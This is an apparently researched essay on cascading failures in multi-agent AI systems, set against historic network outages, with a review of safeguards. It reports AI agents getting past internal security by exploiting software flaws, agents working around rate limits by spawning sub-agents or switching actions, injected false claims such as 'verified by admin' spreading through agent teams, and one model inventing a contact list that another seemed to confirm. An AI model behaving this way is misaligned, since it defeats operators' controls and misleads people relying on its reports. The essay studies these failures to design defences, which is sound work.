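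In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in six kinds of team built on three Qwen models. The teams answered questions that require facts from several documents. A factual error in the material given to every agent lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error given to only one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. The shared error left no agent with a correct copy to check against, and in one team accuracy fell from 38 percent to 8 percent.

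Yu and colleagues also tried to predict which teams are vulnerable. Their method, REPA, runs the same question with and without a planted error and measures how much each agent's input and output change. This gives every agent its own amplification factor, or several if there are different types of error. REPA then multiplies the factors along each path through the team and adds the results.

An invented example shows why the paths matter. A coordinator sends a false claim to two researchers, each of whom passes on 0.7 of it. A writer reads both reports and takes up 0.8 of what is wrong in each. The total is

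2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.12

The team as a whole increased the error even though every agent reduced it. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this unless someone also added up the results.

REPA's ranking of the test conditions by vulnerability had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the individual agents and related the planted error directly to the final output. REPA predicted the size of the damage only slightly better than that method, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. This makes REPA more useful for identifying vulnerable teams than for estimating how badly they will fail.

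The position of the source matters in much larger groups too. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same word from two options. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. The agents took up to twelve times as long to agree on the sparsest networks as they did when any agent could meet any other.

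Agreement that formed more slowly was not more robust. After a group had settled on one word, Passaro and colleagues replaced some of its members with agents that always chose the other word. They measured the share of these agents needed to convert the whole group in half of the runs. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median share was 3 percent when the agents were in the best-connected positions, 16 percent when they were in random positions and 35 percent when they were in the least-connected positions. For most of the models, groups on a network were also easier to convert than groups in which any two agents could meet.

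This is weaker evidence about errors, since neither word was wrong and the agents had no reason to resist except habit. The simulated agents also reproduced choices measured from GPT-4o and three other older models, instead of running a model at each meeting, and one of those models, Llama 3.1, often broke the pattern. But the best-connected positions were the easiest place to start a takeover in every condition tested.

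### What helps an error survive

A reviewer helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the author. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper puts the typical correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

To see what this could mean for a team, suppose that two agents are each wrong on 20 percent of questions. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 4 percent, so the second agent could catch four-fifths of the first one's errors. If right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.77, both would be wrong on

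0.2² + 0.77 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.16

or 16 percent of questions, and the second agent could catch less than a fifth. Real reviewers may do better, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Forecasts are also an extreme case, since a surprising event catches everyone out.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were more accurate, came from the same developer, or shared an underlying design. If a company runs all its agents on the best model available, they may therefore do their own tasks well but be poor at catching each other's errors.

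Errors also survive when no agent is responsible for the whole result. Xie and colleagues' experiment shows that naming a reviewer isn't enough, because a reviewer that accepts the same false premise will approve work consistent with it. Reid and colleagues point out that long plans are especially vulnerable to errors, since there is often no correct plan to compare them with and an early error affects every later step. If the agents belong to different companies, there may be nobody with the authority to inspect all their work.

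The third condition is that agents treat one another's output as established fact. An agent writing a summary rarely shows which statements it checked and which it copied, so the next agent can't easily tell them apart.

### The closest network failure

The spread of a false premise among agents most resembles a route leak. In both, the receiver accepts a false statement from a partner it normally trusts, acts on it and passes it on. Well-connected members do the most damage, as Verizon did in 2019. The message may look normal, so the receiver needs outside information to reject it. Verizon could have checked the register of address blocks, and an agent could check the data source directly. The updates that circulated on the ARPANET are a poorer match, because the harm came from their number rather than from what they reported about the network.

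Route leaks spread because routers trust their neighbours and don't check routes independently. Many agent teams work the same way, and Xie and colleagues have observed errors spreading among agents. Errors can therefore spread between agents as route leaks do, at least when they are statements that agents can't verify from what they know. An agent can correct other errors, whereas a router can only block a leaked route.

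Errors are harder to clean up among agents than in internet routing. A leaked route carries a list of the networks it has passed through, which let engineers trace the 2019 leak to Allegheny and DQE. Traffic recovered once DQE withdrew the bad routes. A false claim passed between agents usually carries no such list. By the time someone notices it, other agents may have reworded it or written code that depends on it, and correcting the agent that started it does not fix their versions or their code.

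## What changes when the controllers are AI agents?

Most of the evidence on groups of AI agents comes from games and writing tasks, with much less from working infrastructure. Mobile networks are a useful intermediate case because programs from several suppliers can control the same radio equipment. In cloud computing, AI agents have started to investigate faults and sometimes fix them.

### Several applications, one antenna

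The radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to its antennas. In an Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN), an operator can install control applications, called xApps, from different suppliers. xApps take measurements and change the radio equipment's settings. An xApp that works well alone may still interfere with another.

A coverage application tries to give every phone a usable signal, while an energy-saving application tries to use less electricity. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) describes conflict between the two as common. If one raises an antenna's transmit power and the other lowers it, the conflict is direct because both control the same setting.

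Suppose instead that the coverage application only tilts the antenna and the energy-saving application only changes its power. Both settings affect how far the signal reaches, so a cut in power can undo what the tilt achieved. This is an indirect conflict, which is harder to detect because no setting receives contradictory commands.

Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, deliberately created conflicts in a 5G network with one radio and five phones. They divided its capacity into three slices of 34, 33 and 33 percent. About every four seconds, a slicing application took away a quarter of the share of any slice using less than half of its share. It gave five percentage points to any slice using its whole share, if that much was available. Another application guaranteed one phone in each slice 40 percent of the total capacity.

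In 17 minutes, their detector logged 147 cases in which a phone's guarantee was larger than its slice and 49 in which the guarantees added up to more than the total capacity. These figures don't show how often such conflicts would occur in practice. No slice could have more than 34 + 5 = 39 percent, so a guarantee of 40 percent was always too large, and three such guarantees always added up to 120 percent. The detector also ignored repeats of the same conflict for 20 seconds, so it could report each one only about 51 times.

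The detector also logged 11 episodes of oscillation, in which a slice's share changed at least four times in a short period. The slicing application averaged its last three readings to prevent this, but the phones' traffic varied too sharply. Since no other application set the slices' shares, the oscillation may have come from a single controller reacting to uneven traffic rather than from a conflict.

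The study didn't measure whether the conflicts harmed phone users. They may have done no harm, because the equipment enforced the limits loosely. In one period of heavy traffic, slices exceeded their limits in 39 percent of the readings. Sinha and colleagues estimate that moving capacity around reduced unmet demand in that period from 13.7 to 12.0 percent of capacity.

Operators can look for conflicts before or after they install an application. PACIFISTA, a system summarised in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), tests applications in a controlled environment, estimates how severely they would conflict and blocks those above a threshold. According to *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026), methods like this can't verify whether the network would still perform tolerably with the remaining conflicts. Other methods resolve conflicts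 on the live network, but only after they appear.

Both applications in Sinha and colleagues' study followed fixed rules and could change only a few numerical settings, so their commands were easy to compare. An AI agent with general-purpose tools has no such short list of settings.

### Claude on call

Software companies keep an engineer on call to respond when something breaks. *Claude on call*, by an Anthropic engineer, describes how the company's AI model Claude has taken over the first response to failures in the system that tests and releases Anthropic's code.

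Claude reads the alerts and decides whether each can wait until morning. During an incident, a coordinating agent starts several others to search logs, measurements and recent code changes in parallel, then combines their findings into a report. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens.

In one case, about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude found that they had stopped when someone turned on a feature that morning, and that it was safe to turn the feature off. An engineer asked a colleague to do so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

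People still make or approve most of the repairs. Claude usually proposes a code change, and an engineer reviews it before it takes effect. But a separate agent has the engineer's permissions and can expand or reverse a new feature's release by itself.

Anthropic, which sells this product, acknowledges that Claude's first answer is sometimes wrong. Its account omits the information that would matter most here, which is how often this happens and whether an agent has ever made an incident worse. Claude keeps a log of lessons from past incidents and reads it before every investigation. This should help it recognise a fault it has seen before, but a wrong lesson could mislead it in every later investigation, much as an error in shared material misled whole teams in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

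### Should an agent respond first?

Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that companies should give agents most of this work, and is building a business on the idea. Tane says companies set their alerts to ignore small problems because they don't want to wake engineers for them. Agents are cheap enough to run thousands of checks where a team now runs fifty, so they could catch a slight slowdown before it becomes an outage. Tane also argues that because agents write much of today's software, relying on people to work out what broke limits how quickly that software can change.

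Under Tane's plan, an agent investigates every alert, fixes what it can, and calls an engineer only when it is stuck, handing over the evidence it has gathered.

Hochstein replied a day later, on 22 August 2026, expecting the plan to work most of the time. But the complexity that lets an agent deal with so many kinds of fault also makes its behaviour hard to predict. Hochstein predicts that agents will one day face an incident they can't handle, try to fix it anyway and make it worse. Engineers will join late and have to understand both the original fault and the agents' actions. They may even have to fight agents that keep repeating failed repairs.

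Both could be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 incidents a year and engineers take an hour to fix each one. Agents then take over and fix 98 of them in ten minutes each, hand one to engineers in time for the usual one-hour fix, and turn the last into a 12-hour outage. Total incident time falls from 100 hours to about 29, so the agents look like a success, but the longest incident lasts 12 hours instead of one.

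Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent can tell when it is stuck. Tane assumes it can. Hochstein's doubts rest partly on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents got past internal security by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, which Hochstein calls unreasonable behaviour for a colleague. The incident shows that agents can pursue a task in ways their owners didn't expect, but not that they misjudge their own repairs. Hochstein cites no outage that has followed the predicted course.

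How much agents may do without approval also matters. Tane sometimes describes the agent's fix as automatic and sometimes as a proposal for an engineer to accept or reject. Hochstein's scenario requires agents that can act alone. Tane suggests that teams first give an agent read-only access to their noisiest alert and compare its conclusions with their own for two weeks. This is a sensible and safe test of diagnosis, but noisy alerts are mostly routine, so teams would learn little about how the agent handles a rare and difficult fault.

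Agents with different goals could cause trouble even if each made sound decisions. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Joe Vaccaro of the network equipment maker Cisco imagines three agents responding to a slow database. One doubles its capacity, another sees unused capacity and removes some, and a third sends more traffic through it. Two minutes later the database is down. The first two agents conflict directly, like two xApps that set the same antenna's power. The scenario is plausible, but the real outages Vaccaro cites in support, including Amazon's in 2025, involved conventional automation.

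### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, several large American services failed within six days. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Downdetector, which collects outage complaints, received 6.4 million reports in the United States in a week, four times the usual number. Many people online blamed AI agents. US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing.

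The explanations published so far are more ordinary:

| Service | Date | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12–13 November | An old software defect, exposed by heavy traffic and reduced capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | A flood of network messages after an equipment upgrade |
| Chase bank | 16 November | An internal software bug |
| United Airlines | 16 November | An unspecified technology problem |
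| Apple | 17 November | A faulty internal update |

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes a cascade in which a hidden Windows defect made the servers that connect users to their email stop responding under heavy load. On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says its system could normally have handled all of this. When servers failed, the service automatically redistributed their traffic, as in Google's example of the ten servers. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the affected servers became unresponsive, although capacity had been only 14 percent below normal.

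The FAA outage resembles the 1980 ARPANET outage. The agency halted nearly all departing flights for about five hours, which disrupted more than 18,000 flights over three days. Its network contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre (The Straits Times, *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*, 2026). This caused about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed the network.

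Some of this is still disputed. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the newly installed device, says it isn't a router and worked as configured. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that a design flaw had gone unnoticed until three elements combined at the same moment, according to *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026), an article in the trade publication CRN. The FAA had installed 68 similar devices without trouble.

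AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI tools were finding flaws so quickly that the company had to release fixes immediately, without testing them as carefully as before (Barmann, 2026, *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*). Senator Mark Warner also blamed rushed patching. This could explain a faulty update like Apple's, but it fits the other outages less well, because Microsoft's defect had arrived in a July update and lain dormant for four months, and the FAA was replacing old equipment.

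In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb said these outages were cascading failures of a decades-old kind and had nothing to do with AI-written code. Mark Giles, whose company runs Downdetector, thought the timing was mostly coincidence. Large outages have become rarer in Downdetector's data since about 2022, though the data can't show what caused them.

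None of the published explanations involves AI agents acting on one another. Most come from the companies responsible, and United's is too brief to rule out much. But Microsoft's and the FAA's are detailed enough to account for those outages without AI agents.

### Four differences from narrow controllers

AI agents can take a much wider range of actions than routers or xApps, which helps with faults that nobody wrote a rule for. In Amazon's 2025 outage, the server manager could only keep retrying, while engineers tried several remedies until one worked. An agent could in principle do what the engineers did. But each extra tool also gives it another way to do damage or interfere with other agents, and the OpenAI incident shows that agents may use powers nobody meant them to have. The wider range probably helps with routine faults, and Anthropic's experience offers some support for this, but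 nobody has published enough evidence to judge whether it helps with rare, severe ones.

Agents also interpret the messages they receive, and the evidence on this is better because it comes from experiments. Interpretation helps when an agent can compare a message with something it already knows. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, agents corrected about a third of the errors they received. Interpretation did harm when a one-sentence warning sent nearly all of Ezaki and colleagues' agents down the same road, and it gave little protection against Xie and colleagues' false notice. An agent that runs infrastructure can often check a claim against live measurements, which the agents in those experiments mostly couldn't do. But measurements don't reveal intentions. Vaccaro points out that an agent can't reliably tell whether another agent's change was deliberate or a mistake. Undoing a mistake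 helps, but if the change was a deliberate repair, the two agents can end up repeatedly undoing each other's changes.

The third difference is that agents adapt to rules. A router that reaches a rate limit stops sending, but an agent may look for another way to finish its task. If an operator forbids it to restart a server more than three times an hour, it might replace the server instead, which could put more load on the system than a fourth restart. This makes safeguards less dependable, and in the OpenAI incident agents did get around a barrier. Adaptation can also be useful, because an operator can change an agent's behaviour with a sentence of instruction instead of new software. When a rule is meant to limit the agent, adaptation seems, on present evidence, more likely to harm than to help, but one security incident can't show how often agents would get around a limit on routine repairs.

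The clearest advantage of AI agents is that they can notice and discuss a failure. The ARPANET's nodes copied the same three updates for hours and could not report that anything was odd. Claude can describe what it sees, propose a cause, take a correction from an engineer and check whether the repair worked. Anthropic's 14-minute median is the best available figure for this, but it measures how soon the analysis arrives, not whether it is right.

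An agent can notice a problem and still respond badly. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, most of the agents that crowded onto one road gave the risk of crowding as their reason for choosing it. Agents also need a working channel to communicate. Anthropic's agent uses the chat service Slack and relies on several other online tools. During an outage, an on-call agent could lose the tools it needs to make repairs, as Facebook's engineers did in 2021, or lose its connection to the model that runs it.

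## Which safeguards ended the network failures, and do they work on AI agents?

The measures that ended network outages were mostly different from those that engineers adopted afterwards to prevent another:

| Incident | What ended it | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, 1980 | Operators made every node ignore node 50's updates | A stricter rule for which update counts as later |
| ARPANET route swings, 1980s | Traffic fell | Limits on a line's reported cost and on how fast it could change |
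| AT&T, 1990 | Engineers cut the signalling load | AT&T went back to its old software |
| Allegheny and Verizon leak, 2019 | DQE stopped announcing the routes | No single fix, but more networks came to reject invalid routes |
| Optus, 2023 | Staff reset routers by hand | Border routers now stop large routing changes from spreading inwards |
| Cloudflare and Amazon congestion, August 2025 | Cloudflare rate-limited a customer and rerouted traffic | The two companies are coordinating their adjustments |
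| Amazon's cloud, October 2025 | Staff restored a record, limited incoming work and switched off automatic failover | A cap on the capacity one load balancer may remove, and limits tied to queue length |

Most of the outages ended when people reduced the load, stopped a source from sending bad messages or switched automation off. The Optus outage instead ended when staff reconnected working routers that a safeguard had disconnected. Limits built into the controllers were the main means of prevention.

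Operators need both a way to cut the load and built-in limits. Cutting the load can work before anyone fully understands a fault, but someone has to notice the fault and still be able to reach the system. Built-in limits act immediately but protect only against problems someone anticipated.

The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues sorts groups of AI agents by who governs them. An organisation that runs every agent can impose any control itself. When several organisations share a platform or an agreement, some controls have to come through that platform or agreement, because no member can impose them on the others' agents. On the open internet, controls depend on voluntary standards. The framework lists options for each case and leaves the choice to the organisation.

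OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes security advice for software developers, includes cascading failures in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. Velida's *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents* quotes OWASP's ten guidelines on cascading failures. More than 100 experts and organisations contributed to the list, which is a good reason to try the guidelines but doesn't show how well they work.

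### Limits on messages and on the size of a change

A rate limit works only if it covers the messages that multiply. The ARPANET's limit failed in 1980 because it didn't cover copies of old updates, while the 1987 limits worked because they applied to every report.

AI agents could escape a limit in a similar way by starting other agents. Suppose each agent is limited to ten requests a minute. If one agent starts five others, and each of those starts five more, the resulting 31 agents can send 310 requests a minute without any of them breaking the limit. Reid and colleagues list a control that would prevent this, in which the platform caps how many agents run at once, how many requests they make and what resources they use.

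Agents may not restrain themselves without such a cap. Reid and colleagues describe simulations in which language models shared a renewable resource, such as the fish in a fishery. In most rounds the models used it up quickly, although they could have made it last. An organisation that restrains its own agents may just leave more for other organisations' agents, so Reid and colleagues argue that the shared platform has to enforce the limit. The simulations suggest that a limit is needed but don't show that a particular one would work.

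OWASP recommends quotas, pausing commands that spread unusually fast, and circuit breakers, which temporarily stop requests to a failing part. A quota on one type of action may not be enough, because an agent that reaches a limit on restarting servers might replace them instead. A cap on how many servers may be out of service at once, for any reason, limits both actions.

### Backing off after a failure

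TCP's rule of sending less after a loss worked because a lost packet almost always meant a full queue, and because senders held back new data as well as retries.

Waiting before retrying a failed request mainly helps an AI agent when the service is overloaded. It is less likely to help if the agent's permission has lapsed or the request made no sense. Services can help agents decide whether to wait by stating why they refused a request and when to try again.

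Retries also multiply when agents work in layers. Suppose a tool tries each request four times before it reports a failure, an agent calls the tool up to four times, and a supervisor gives the job to up to four agents in turn. One job can then send

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

requests to a service that is already struggling, although no layer has tried more than four times. If only the tool retries, the service receives four.

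Waiting times should vary randomly so that agents don't all return at the same time. Ordinary software should choose the times, because language models are bad at choosing randomly, even when told to.

The detailed case for backing off comes from networks. Velida quotes only OWASP's general advice to assume that the language model, the agent's components and outside services can all become unavailable.

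### Checking messages between owners

Route filters worked when the receiving network could check a route against independent information, such as a signed record, and could drop a bad route without losing the good ones. Xie and colleagues built a defence for agent teams that tries to meet both conditions. Their tests are the most detailed evidence on how any of these safeguards works for agents.

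The agent teams worked on data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge questions. The researchers planted a false claim in an ordinary message. When they stated the claim plainly, it rarely reached the final result, even without a defence. In other runs, they added a phrase such as "verified by admin" or presented the claim as an urgent security fix. These disguised claims reached the final result in 77 to 100 percent of runs in five of the six frameworks, and in 32 to 52 percent in the sixth.

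The defence is a program that sits between the agents and handles each message as follows:

1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each one with claims it has already confirmed. It lets through those that follow from them and blocks those that contradict them.
3. It treats the remaining claims according to its mode. The fast mode passes them on with a label saying they are uncertain. The balanced mode checks only those from influential agents, such as one that summarises the others' work. The strict mode checks them all, using a store of facts and a language model.
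4. If it has blocked any claim, it returns the message to the sender with the evidence and asks for a new version. After a set number of attempts it leaves out the blocked claims and sends the rest.

Xie and colleagues compared the three modes with three simpler defences, using one framework for each of three team structures. The table shows averages for the disguised claims only, because the plain ones mostly failed anyway:

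| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable |
|---|---|---|
| Strict mode | 93% | 91% |
| Balanced mode | 90% | 89% |
| Fast mode | 86% | 84% |
| Filter on whole messages | 69% | 1% |
| Check on which agent may hand work to which | 68% | 2% |
| Agents review their own output | 6% | 6% |

A safeguard can remove too much. The filter on whole messages kept the false claim out of most results, but almost none of those results were usable. BGP's original error rule had a similar flaw, since one malformed attribute could make a router lose all of a neighbour's routes. Dropping a single claim instead of the whole message is closer to BGP's newer rule.

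Detecting a false claim did little good unless the program also blocked it. When the researchers switched off blocking in the strict mode, only 3.1 percent of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2 percent with no defence at all. The program also used almost five times as many tokens, the pieces of text that suppliers use to measure and price a model's work.

Across all the attacks, the strict mode used about 57,600 tokens for each usable result, and the fast mode used about 21,200. The strict mode took 218 seconds, compared with 150 for the fast mode. The fast mode is probably the better choice for most tasks, since it provides most of the protection with little more than a third of the tokens.

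A company may get worse results than these. Xie and colleagues built the store of facts themselves, and a company's own records may be incomplete or out of date. The simulated attackers also didn't change their approach when the defence blocked them, whereas real attackers might. In one framework, 23 percent of the false security fixes got through in every mode.

Outside evidence can also help without a filter. Yu and colleagues used their REPA method to find the agent whose work had deteriorated more than its inputs could explain, then gave that agent documents retrieved for the original question. Average accuracy was 19 percentage points higher than without retrieval, and token use was 16 percent higher. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent.

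*Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* (Henderson and Nagpal, 2025), an early draft of OWASP's guidance, suggests that a second agent approve critical actions. The second agent would add less protection if it ran the same model as the first.

Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free text between agents with forms that have fixed fields. In their example, a travel assistant asks a booking agent for a flight but doesn't mention the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books business class from the wrong city. With a form, the empty field would have made the booking agent ask for the airport. But BGP's messages also have a fixed format, and networks still leak routes. A form also can't guarantee that two companies mean the same thing by "deadline" or "authorised", so their agreement has to define such terms.

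Recording where information came from would also help. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet couldn't find the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A record of who made the file, and from what, might have ended the search sooner. Using models from different companies did not prevent the mistake. The operators eventually banned o3 after months of similar trouble, much as the ARPANET's operators cut off node 50.

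### Checking that information is still current

In Amazon's 2025 outage, a program checked once that its plan was the newest, then applied it much later. A check is reliable only if nothing can change between the check and the action. Engineers can ensure this by combining the two into a single step, such as "replace the record only if it still contains plan 150". The system that holds the record then makes the comparison, so a slow program can't overwrite a newer plan.

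AI agents need this more than most controllers because they take longer to decide. Suppose other agents change a record at random about once a minute. If an agent reads the record and acts t seconds later, the probability that somebody has changed it in the meantime is

1 − e^(−t/60)

For a controller that takes 20 milliseconds, this is about 0.03 percent. For an agent that takes 20 seconds, it is 28 percent.

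Reid and colleagues recommend checking an agent's permission at every important action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. Withdrawing permission during a task should interrupt the agent. OWASP, as quoted by Velida, recommends credentials that last for only one task and a check of every high-impact action against written rules just before it happens.

Better information can still cause problems if every agent acts on it at once. In the server game, telling agents that a failed server might have recovered helped them meet their deadlines, but when they had proof that it had recovered, almost all of them went to it at the same time.

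Correcting the information may not be enough either. Henderson and Nagpal point out that an agent may keep following saved plans that it based on the old information. Operators would need to find and delete those plans too.

### A way in that doesn't depend on the failing system

The ARPANET's operators could reach most nodes only through the network that had failed. Facebook had a separate emergency network in 2021 but lost that too. A second route in is useful only if it shares nothing important with the first, and operators can't be sure of that until they have tried it with the main system switched off.

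Amazon's engineers had a milder version of this problem. AWS says they first had to repair internal tools that the rest of the recovery depended on, which took until 1:15 a.m., more than an hour before they restored the database's record. The company had designed the programs that update these records to depend on as few other systems as possible, so they could help in any recovery. That design didn't help this time because the fault was in the programs.

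For AI agents, the equivalent is a way to stop them that doesn't require their cooperation. Reid and colleagues say reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, take away its tools, undo planned actions and return the work to people. They also suggest that an agent that starts other agents should pass shutdown signals on to them.

However, a crashed supervisor can't pass on a signal. Another of their controls avoids this problem by stopping each agent after a time limit unless somebody renews the limit. But a long task may then stop halfway, and the agents may all need renewal at once, as Amazon's leases did.

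Reid and colleagues advise testing with deliberate faults, such as missing agents, late replies and tools that contradict each other. They also suggest slipping known errors into the queue of actions awaiting approval to see whether human reviewers notice them. According to Velida, OWASP recommends replaying the past week's actions in a separate copy of the system before giving agents more freedom. A replay would catch only problems that an ordinary week can trigger, and AT&T's faulty software ran for a month without major trouble.

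### When every member uses the same safeguard

Several of these outages involved a protective rule that made sense for a single faulty machine but did harm when the cause affected every machine. Optus's routers disconnected at the same route limit, and Facebook's DNS servers all withdrew when they lost contact with the data centres. In both cases, the rule removed most of the capacity. AT&T's switches shut themselves down to avoid spreading damage, but this rule spread the fault.

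A cap on how many servers a system may remove from service limits the damage from a faulty health check. Suppose ten servers each run at 70 percent of capacity, and the check wrongly marks six of them as failed. If the system removes all six, the load on the other four rises to 175 percent of their capacity. If it may remove only two, the remaining eight run at 87.5 percent and users notice nothing.

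The cap has a drawback when the check is right. If six servers really have failed, four broken ones stay in service and about half of all requests fail. But without the cap, the four working servers would carry the same 175 percent load and might fail too. The cap is therefore a reasonable choice when staff can't tell whether the machines or the check is at fault.

This safeguard is especially valuable when no replacement machines are available. On the morning of 20 October, failed health checks also caused machines to be removed from Lambda, the service through which AWS runs customers' code on demand, when new machines were hard to start. Staff delayed background jobs so that requests from waiting users could go first. An operator of AI agents would similarly need to decide in advance which work can wait.

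Staggering helps with actions that everyone must eventually take. If Amazon's server manager had renewed its leases in small groups, the early renewals could have succeeded before they timed out. Giving agents different information can also help. In the two-road game, warning only some agents led to shorter trips than warning all of them.

Some advice on AI agents overlooks this hazard. *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson from the security company Snyk, recommends that automation halt whenever it is uncertain. That is sensible for one agent about to delete a database. But if hundreds of copies of one model run a service and all read the same confusing alarm, they may all halt and take the service down. Limiting how many can stop at once would prevent this, but it would be the wrong rule if the agents themselves were doing the damage. Operators therefore need to decide, for each task,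 whether stopping is safer than carrying on.

Reid and colleagues suggest automatic responses that become stronger in stages, from slowing agents down to pausing the whole system. They also advise keeping the thresholds secret so that agents don't learn to stay just below them. Staff still need to know the thresholds, and Optus's network team didn't know theirs.

A program that checks every message can become a shared weakness. If the defence that Xie and colleagues tested confirmed a false claim, it would endorse that claim to every agent and block statements that contradicted it. If the program stopped, the team's messages would stop too. Xie and colleagues didn't test either case.

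### Agents have no common operator

One objection is that AI agents have no shared protocol, no common operator and no standards body that covers them all. TCP's rules relieved congestion because nearly all senders followed them. Nobody can make every company's agents back off in the same way.

The internet's networks had no common operator either, but they still adopted safeguards. It took about seven years before most routes had signed origins, but the signatures helped well before every network checked them.

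This reply is only partly convincing. The internet's networks did share a protocol, BGP, and a body that could propose changes to it. Seven years is also a long time for products that change every few months. Reid and colleagues use air travel as a model. Flights between Sydney and Singapore are routine, even though two countries regulate them, because there is a shared international framework. But national regulators back that framework, and agents on the open internet have no equivalent.

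The objection applies to some safeguards more than others. A company needs no one else's agreement to check incoming messages, confirm an agent's permissions when it acts, and keep an independent way to stop its agents. These measures also protect the company that pays for them, so it has a reason to adopt them.

Limits on an agent's own requests mostly benefit other people, so companies will probably be slower to adopt them. Services that receive the requests, such as databases and marketplaces, don't have to wait. They can refuse requests above a quota whoever owns the agent, as Cloudflare did with its customer in 2025. This works as long as refusing a request takes much less computing than answering it and one owner can't get round the quota by using many identities.

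Nearly all the leading agent products rely on three families of models, so agents also have something close to a common supplier. One of these suppliers could train its models to back off, or build the rule into the software that connects them to tools, and reach a large share of all agents within weeks, much faster than any internet standard could. But a mistake in the rule would spread just as fast, as a mistake did when AT&T updated all its switches.
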